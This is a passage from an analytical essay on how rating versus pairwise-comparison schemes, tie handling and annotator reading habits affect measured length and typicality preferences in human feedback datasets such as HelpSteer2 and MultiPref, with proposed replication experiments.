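The interval in the top row is misleadingly narrow because it assumes that the datasets do not differ. The interval in the bottom row is the relevant one for a developer who is about to collect new ratings, and it includes values at which raters prefer the shorter response. It is wide mainly because three datasets provide little information about how a fourth might differ.

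The published length coefficients are in different units, so someone would have to refit them all with the same definition of length and the same control variables before using them in such a model.

Only HelpSteer provides an estimate of α from pairs matched on correctness, and a single dataset can't show how much α varies between datasets (ω). If the standard deviation between datasets were 0.2, a new dataset's true α could lie anywhere from about 0 to 1.14, compared with the published interval of 0.43 to 0.71 for HelpSteer. The 0.2 is only an illustration, but no published result rules it out.

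### A replication that would settle the question

The easiest useful step is to repeat the matched regression on HelpSteer2, using the same two base models and raw units and including a term for length. A clearly positive α would show that the result isn't confined to the original HelpSteer responses. An α near zero would be harder to interpret, because both the responses and the judgements would have changed.

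Separating people from responses takes a crossed experiment. Researchers would draw pairs from many existing datasets, recruit several groups of annotators, and randomly assign each group some pairs from every dataset, with the same instructions for everyone. The estimates could then be split into parts:

α for dataset d and group g = overall α + dataset effect + group effect + interaction

In MultiPref, two groups of people already rate the same set of responses, on a small scale. Extending this design would require about 6,200 independent pairs per group to detect a difference of 0.10 per standard deviation between two groups with 80% power.

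The number of datasets matters more than the number of pairs for estimating ω, which measures how much α varies across datasets. With four datasets and negligible sampling error, the 95% interval for ω runs from 0.6 to 3.7 times its estimate, and with ten it runs from 0.7 to 1.8 times. Ten sources of responses would also cover more combinations of length, style and quality than any single dataset.

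The analysis should match or adjust for independently rated quality and include length, as in the proposed reanalysis of HelpSteer. If α then stayed positive for nearly every dataset and group, it would be reasonable to say that human raters prefer typical responses. If α varied mainly by dataset, the published coefficient would reflect HelpSteer's responses at least as much as its raters.

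## Whether the estimates hold across ways of asking

The HelpSteer estimate of α comes from scores for individual responses, while the arena estimates of λ come from votes between two responses. These methods could give different coefficients even if the same people judged the same text. A rater scoring one response has to decide what a 3 means, while a rater comparing two can choose based on any difference between them, and a difference in length is easy to see.

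### How ratings become pairs

Analysts usually turn ratings into pairs by counting the higher-scoring response as the winner and dropping ties, as in the HelpSteer regression.

The remaining pairs are a selected group, because annotators saw a difference of at least one point in each. The dropped pairs are close calls, where a mild preference for length or familiar wording is most likely to decide the outcome.

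In a hypothetical set of 1,000 response pairs, one response is always 100 words longer than the other. The longer response scores higher in 300 pairs, the shorter one scores higher in 200, and they tie in 500.

| Treatment of the 500 ties | Longer response's share of wins | λ per 100 words |
|---|---|---|
| Drop them | 60% | 0.41 |
| Count each as half a win for both responses | 55% | 0.20 |
| Model a tie as a third outcome | 57% (predicted for a forced choice) | 0.27 |
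| Ask annotators to choose, and 70% choose the longer response | 65% | 0.62 |

The third row uses an ordered logit, which assumes that annotators give different scores only when the difference they perceive exceeds some threshold c:

P(longer scores higher) = σ(λ − c)

P(shorter scores higher) = σ(−λ − c)

Setting these to 0.3 and 0.2 gives λ = 0.27 and c = 1.12.

The first three rows use identical scores, but λ is twice as large in the first as in the second. The Compar:IA researchers dropped ties and the RSI Arena researchers counted them as half-wins, so the two teams would get different coefficients from the same votes. The last row needs new judgements, because we can't tell from equal scores which response an annotator would choose if they had to pick one. If annotators split the tied pairs evenly, a forced choice would give 0.20 instead of 0.62.

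The number of points on the rating scale can also change λ, even if nobody's opinion changes, because a scale with fewer points usually produces more ties.

### Ratings and comparisons of the same responses

HelpSteer2 and its companion HelpSteer2-Preference contain both ratings and pairwise preferences for the same responses. At least three annotators rated each response, compared with one in HelpSteer. *HelpSteer2* reports that annotators rated the two responses to a prompt one after the other, so that the gap between the scores would reflect the difference in quality. The ratings were therefore already partly comparative.

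The annotators then compared the two responses without a tie option, but averaging brought ties back. For example, two slight preferences for Response 1 and one for Response 2 average −0.33, which rounds to zero. Combining the percentages that Wang and colleagues report for the two schemes gives this approximate breakdown:

| Result | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| A winner under both schemes | 66% |
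| Equal helpfulness scores, but a preference in the comparison | 12% |
| Different helpfulness scores, but no overall preference | 7% |
| A tie under both schemes | 15% |

Annotators consistently preferred one response in 45.5% of the pairs with equal helpfulness scores. An analyst who has only the ratings would miss all of these preferences.

The schemes mostly agree on the remaining pairs. The difference in helpfulness scores correlates at 0.90 with the direction and strength of the preference. Switching from ratings to comparisons would therefore change λ mainly through the 12% of pairs that gain a winner and the 7% that lose one. Suppose the longer response won 70% of the pairs that gain a winner and 57% of all the others. Overall, it would win 57% of the time under ratings and 59% under comparisons, which raises the log-odds from 0.28 to 0.36.

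Annotators in HelpSteer2-Preference compared the two responses just after scoring them, and they may have wanted their choice to match their scores. Scores and choices may therefore agree less when annotators give them separately.

Before filtering, annotators agreed about as much on preferences as on helpfulness scores. Wang and colleagues report a weighted Cohen's kappa, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones, of 0.489 for the raw preferences and 0.465 for the initial helpfulness scores. After filtering, the figures rose to 0.878 and 0.791. But the filtering partly involved keeping the three judgements that agreed most, so the higher final figure for preferences doesn't show that comparing responses is more reliable than scoring them.

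### Length and verbosity in HelpSteer2

HelpSteer and HelpSteer2 both asked for a separate verbosity score, but the scores relate to helpfulness differently in the two datasets.

| Correlation with the helpfulness score | HelpSteer | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Verbosity score | 0.26 | 0.06 |
| Response length in characters | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| Correctness score | 0.85 | 0.94 |

*HelpSteer2* interprets the lower correlations as a sign that verbosity influenced annotators less. The correlations pool responses to different prompts, however, so they can't show which of two answers to the same prompt an annotator would prefer. The responses also changed, coming from several models and some human writers instead of one model, and their average length tripled from about 500 to 1,500 characters. Extra length may add less to an answer's rating once the answer is fairly long.

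The separate verbosity question can't explain the change, since annotators answered it in both datasets. In HelpSteer, helpfulness scores rose somewhat with verbosity even though annotators could rate verbosity separately.

Correctness and helpfulness scores are almost interchangeable in HelpSteer2, so repeating the matched regression there would drop many pairs with equal correctness scores because their helpfulness scores are also equal. The direct comparisons would provide a winner for some of these pairs.

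### Reward models trained on each scheme

Wang and colleagues trained reward models on the ratings and on the comparisons, starting from the same 70-billion-parameter model. They tested the reward models on RewardBench, where each has to score the better of two responses higher.

| Training data and method | RewardBench score |
|---|---|
| Helpfulness ratings, squared error | 93.0 |
| Comparisons, ordinary Bradley–Terry | 91.5 |
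| Comparisons, Bradley–Terry weighted by strength of preference | 92.7 |
| Ratings first, then weighted comparisons | 93.7 |

The weighted version of Bradley–Terry training multiplies a pair's loss by 1, 2 or 3, depending on how much better annotators found the chosen response. Wang and colleagues conclude that the format of the judgements matters little if training uses all the information in them. In their early experiments, though, preferences derived from rating differences worked less well for Bradley–Terry training than preferences collected directly.

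Reward models with similar accuracy can have different biases, as the ordinary and length-corrected models trained on HH did. The lengths of the language models' answers are a more direct clue, but they don't isolate the effect of how people were asked either. Models trained directly on the comparisons with DPO wrote about 1,500 characters per answer, down from 1,729 before training. The model trained with REINFORCE to maximise the score of a reward model built from both ratings and comparisons wrote 2,200. The DPO models may have moved towards the length of HelpSteer2's responses, and the experiment didn't include a model trained on ratings alone.

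Separate ratings let developers adjust for verbosity afterwards. *HelpSteer2* trains reward models to predict all five attributes, then searches for the weighted sum that performs best on RewardBench. The best weight for verbosity was −0.33 for the larger model and −0.40 for the smaller one. For the larger model, using helpfulness alone lowered the RewardBench result by only 1%. The weights were chosen for their benchmark performance, so the negative values aren't evidence that annotators disliked long answers.

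### Estimating α and λ under both schemes

None of these comparisons estimates α or λ, but the data allow it:

1. Take every pair with two helpfulness scores and a direct comparison, including ties. Compute the typicality and length differences in raw units.
2. Fit the same regression twice, once with the winner according to the ratings and once with the winner according to the comparison. Include a constant for position, because annotators favoured the second response by about 5 percentage points under both schemes.
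3. Repeat both fits on only the pairs that have a winner under both schemes.
4. Fit an ordered logit that keeps the ties.
5. Resample whole prompts and recalculate the difference between the two λ's each time, then do the same for α. This gives an interval for each difference, allowing for the fact that both fits use the same pairs.

If the coefficients differ in step 2 but not in step 3, the schemes differ mainly in which pairs they leave out. If the coefficients still differ in step 3, annotators reversed some of their verdicts in a way related to length or typicality.

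The six grades of preference allow a further test. If annotators use length only to break near-ties, the longer response should win more often among slight preferences than among strong ones.

### When different people use each scheme

Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, used separate groups of crowd workers to avoid carry-over from one judgement to the next. Thirteen workers scored responses one at a time on a scale of 1 to 7. Another thirteen compared the same responses in 500 pairs, with ties allowed. Four workers judged each item, and the researchers combined three of their judgements to get a result. The table gives the percentage of pairs with each combination of results.

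| | Comparison: equal | Comparison: Response 1 | Comparison: Response 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings: equal | 13.3% | 12.4% | 15.1% |
| Ratings: Response 1 | 8.2% | 13.1% | 7.8% |
| Ratings: Response 2 | 9.3% | 6.4% | 14.2% |

The two schemes gave different results for 59.4% of the pairs. In most of these, only one scheme produced a tie. The schemes produced opposite winners in 14.2% of all pairs, or about a third of the pairs where both produced a winner.

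Much of this could be ordinary disagreement between people. Bansal and colleagues also checked a fourth worker's comparison against the majority of the other three, giving half a point when only one side called a tie, and found 62.7% agreement. By the same rule, the ratings agreed with the comparisons 63.1% (40.6 + 45.0/2), about as well as the extra worker did. But three combined ratings should be less noisy than one person's choice, so asking for ratings instead of comparisons may still have had some effect.

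In a third version, workers saw both responses together and scored each from 1 to 7. In 58% of pairs, the winner by these scores differed from the winner by the one-at-a-time scores. Showing the responses together may matter as much as replacing scores with a choice, but the study did not repeat the one-at-a-time ratings, so it is unclear how much they vary on their own.

Neither scheme showed a preference for longer responses. In the comparisons, the preferred and rejected responses both averaged 49.5 words. In the ratings, average length stayed between 45 and 50 words for every score from 2 to 7, with no upward trend. Bansal and colleagues caution that this doesn't mean people never prefer longer answers. A limit on generation length kept all the responses short, which left little room for a length effect under either scheme.

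The study doesn't clearly show which way raters are biased on other features. Its abstract describes a case in which raters rewarded a denser response, but an example in the paper shows raters penalising a dense response that the comparison group preferred.

Whether people rated or compared responses also affected which language model looked better. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on GPT-3.5's ratings and another on its comparisons, then used each to pick the best of 64 responses. When people compared these picks with a reference model's responses, the comparison-trained reward model improved the win rate by 11.2 points and the rating-trained one by 5.3. When people rated the responses instead, the gains were 4.3 points for the comparison-trained model and 5.0 for the rating-trained one.

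Later evidence on which scheme is better is mixed. The lawyers in JudgmentBench recognised the better answer more often by comparing answers than by scoring them against a rubric. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (de Langis, Walker and colleagues, 2025) summarises a 2025 study by Dsouza and Kovatchev as finding preferences and ratings about equally reliable.

### Telling annotators to ignore length

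Clearer instructions can make annotators more consistent. While collecting HelpSteer2, the team clarified how the guidelines applied to difficult cases, and agreement on verbosity rose from 0.34 to 0.54. But the team also removed annotators it didn't trust and kept only the judgements that agreed most, so it's unclear how much of the rise came from the instructions.

It is unclear whether telling annotators to ignore length lowers λ. To test this, researchers could randomly assign annotators to either the standard instructions or the same instructions plus a sentence saying that length should not count in itself. Both groups would judge the sets of concise, padded and fuller answers described earlier. If the added sentence works, padded answers would win less often but fuller ones would not. If both won less often, annotators would be overcorrecting by marking down useful detail as well as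 padding. With only ordinary pairs, λ would fall in either case, so researchers couldn't tell whether annotators were overcorrecting.

An instruction to ignore typicality is harder to write, because annotators can't see a response's probability under a base model. Researchers could ask them not to reward familiar phrasing, but familiar phrasing may also be clearer.

### How annotators read the responses

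De Langis and colleagues recorded how people read before choosing, using mouse tracking as a cheaper substitute for eye tracking. All the text was blurred, and participants moved the cursor over words to reveal them. Each of the 300 participants judged ten pairs from the helpfulness part of HH, and three people judged each of the 1,000 pairs.

Participants often chose before reading everything. They rarely skipped the beginning of a response but skipped more towards the end, especially in the response they rejected. In 54% of trials they went back to an earlier section, most often one in the response they eventually chose.

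If annotators don't finish a long answer, the part they skip can still affect their ratings by making the answer look longer, but its typicality can't, because they haven't read the words. A per-token average over the whole response would then include text that some annotators didn't read, which is a reason to try measuring typicality over the opening alone.

Adding the number of words read to the regression as a control would be a mistake. People seem to read less of a response once they have decided against it, so this number partly reflects the preference the regression is meant to explain. Using a fixed portion of each response, such as the first half, avoids the problem.

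The share of words that participants read was almost the same whether they agreed with each other (58%) or disagreed (57%). De Langis and colleagues take this as a sign that skimming doesn't necessarily harm quality. But people who skim and rely on the same cue, such as length, would also agree. The study doesn't estimate how length affects the choice, and its method may change that effect. Some pilot participants complained that moving the mouse slowed their reading, which makes long answers more tiresome than on an ordinary screen.

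### Response times and stated strength

A quick decision can indicate a strong preference. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) tried to use this to train reward models on MultiPref. It ranks comparisons by a sign of preference strength, such as decision speed, and trains the model to give larger score differences to stronger preferences.

Kaufmann and colleagues found that response time depended more on the amount of text than on the strength of the preference. They estimated strength from agreement among the four annotators of each pair.

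| Relationship | Typical correlation within an annotator |
|---|---|
| Response time and text length | +0.47 |
| Response time and agreement | −0.08 |
| Response time and agreement, among texts of similar length | −0.05 |
| Text length and agreement | −0.07 |

Annotators took longer over longer texts and agreed slightly less about them. Giving quick decisions more weight would therefore favor short texts, and λ would reflect those texts more than the rest. The recorded times also include time spent on extra questions about strength, separate aspects and reasons, so they are a poor measure of how long the choice itself took.

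These correlations concern how much text annotators had to judge. They don't show whether annotators preferred the longer response in a pair.

MultiPref's annotators also said whether each preference was slight or clear. Training with this information raised the score on RewardBench 2, a newer version of the benchmark, by 0.6 points, which wasn't statistically significant. Using agreement among annotators raised it by 3.0 points. Weighting by strength in HelpSteer2-Preference helped more than using stated strength did in MultiPref, perhaps because HelpSteer2-Preference averaged strengths over three people, so they partly measured agreement. The two studies used different benchmarks and training methods, so this explanation is tentative.

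Kaufmann and colleagues dropped ties, which made up 26% of the annotations, although they point out that a tie is evidence that the difference is small.

### Separating the scheme from the annotators

If each scheme is given to a different group of annotators, the groups may differ by chance. Suppose annotators' individual length coefficients have a standard deviation of 0.2. The difference between the average coefficients of two random groups of 13 would then have a 95% range of ±0.15, even if everyone judged unlimited pairs and the scheme had no effect.

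A better experiment would have every annotator use every scheme, on different pairs and in random order:

- score single responses, with the two answers to a prompt far apart in the session;
- score two responses side by side;
- choose between two responses, with a tie option;
- choose between two responses, without a tie option.

Different people would judge each pair under all four schemes. The instructions would otherwise be identical, and some annotators would repeat pairs under the same scheme to measure ordinary inconsistency. The analysis could use

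logit P(A beats B) = (λ + d_s + b_j) × length difference + other terms

where d_s is the effect of scheme s on the length coefficient, set to zero for one reference scheme, and b_j is annotator j's departure from the average. Similar terms would estimate the effect of the scheme on α. The first two schemes differ only in whether annotators see the responses together, the second and third in whether they give scores or make a choice, and the last two in the tie option.
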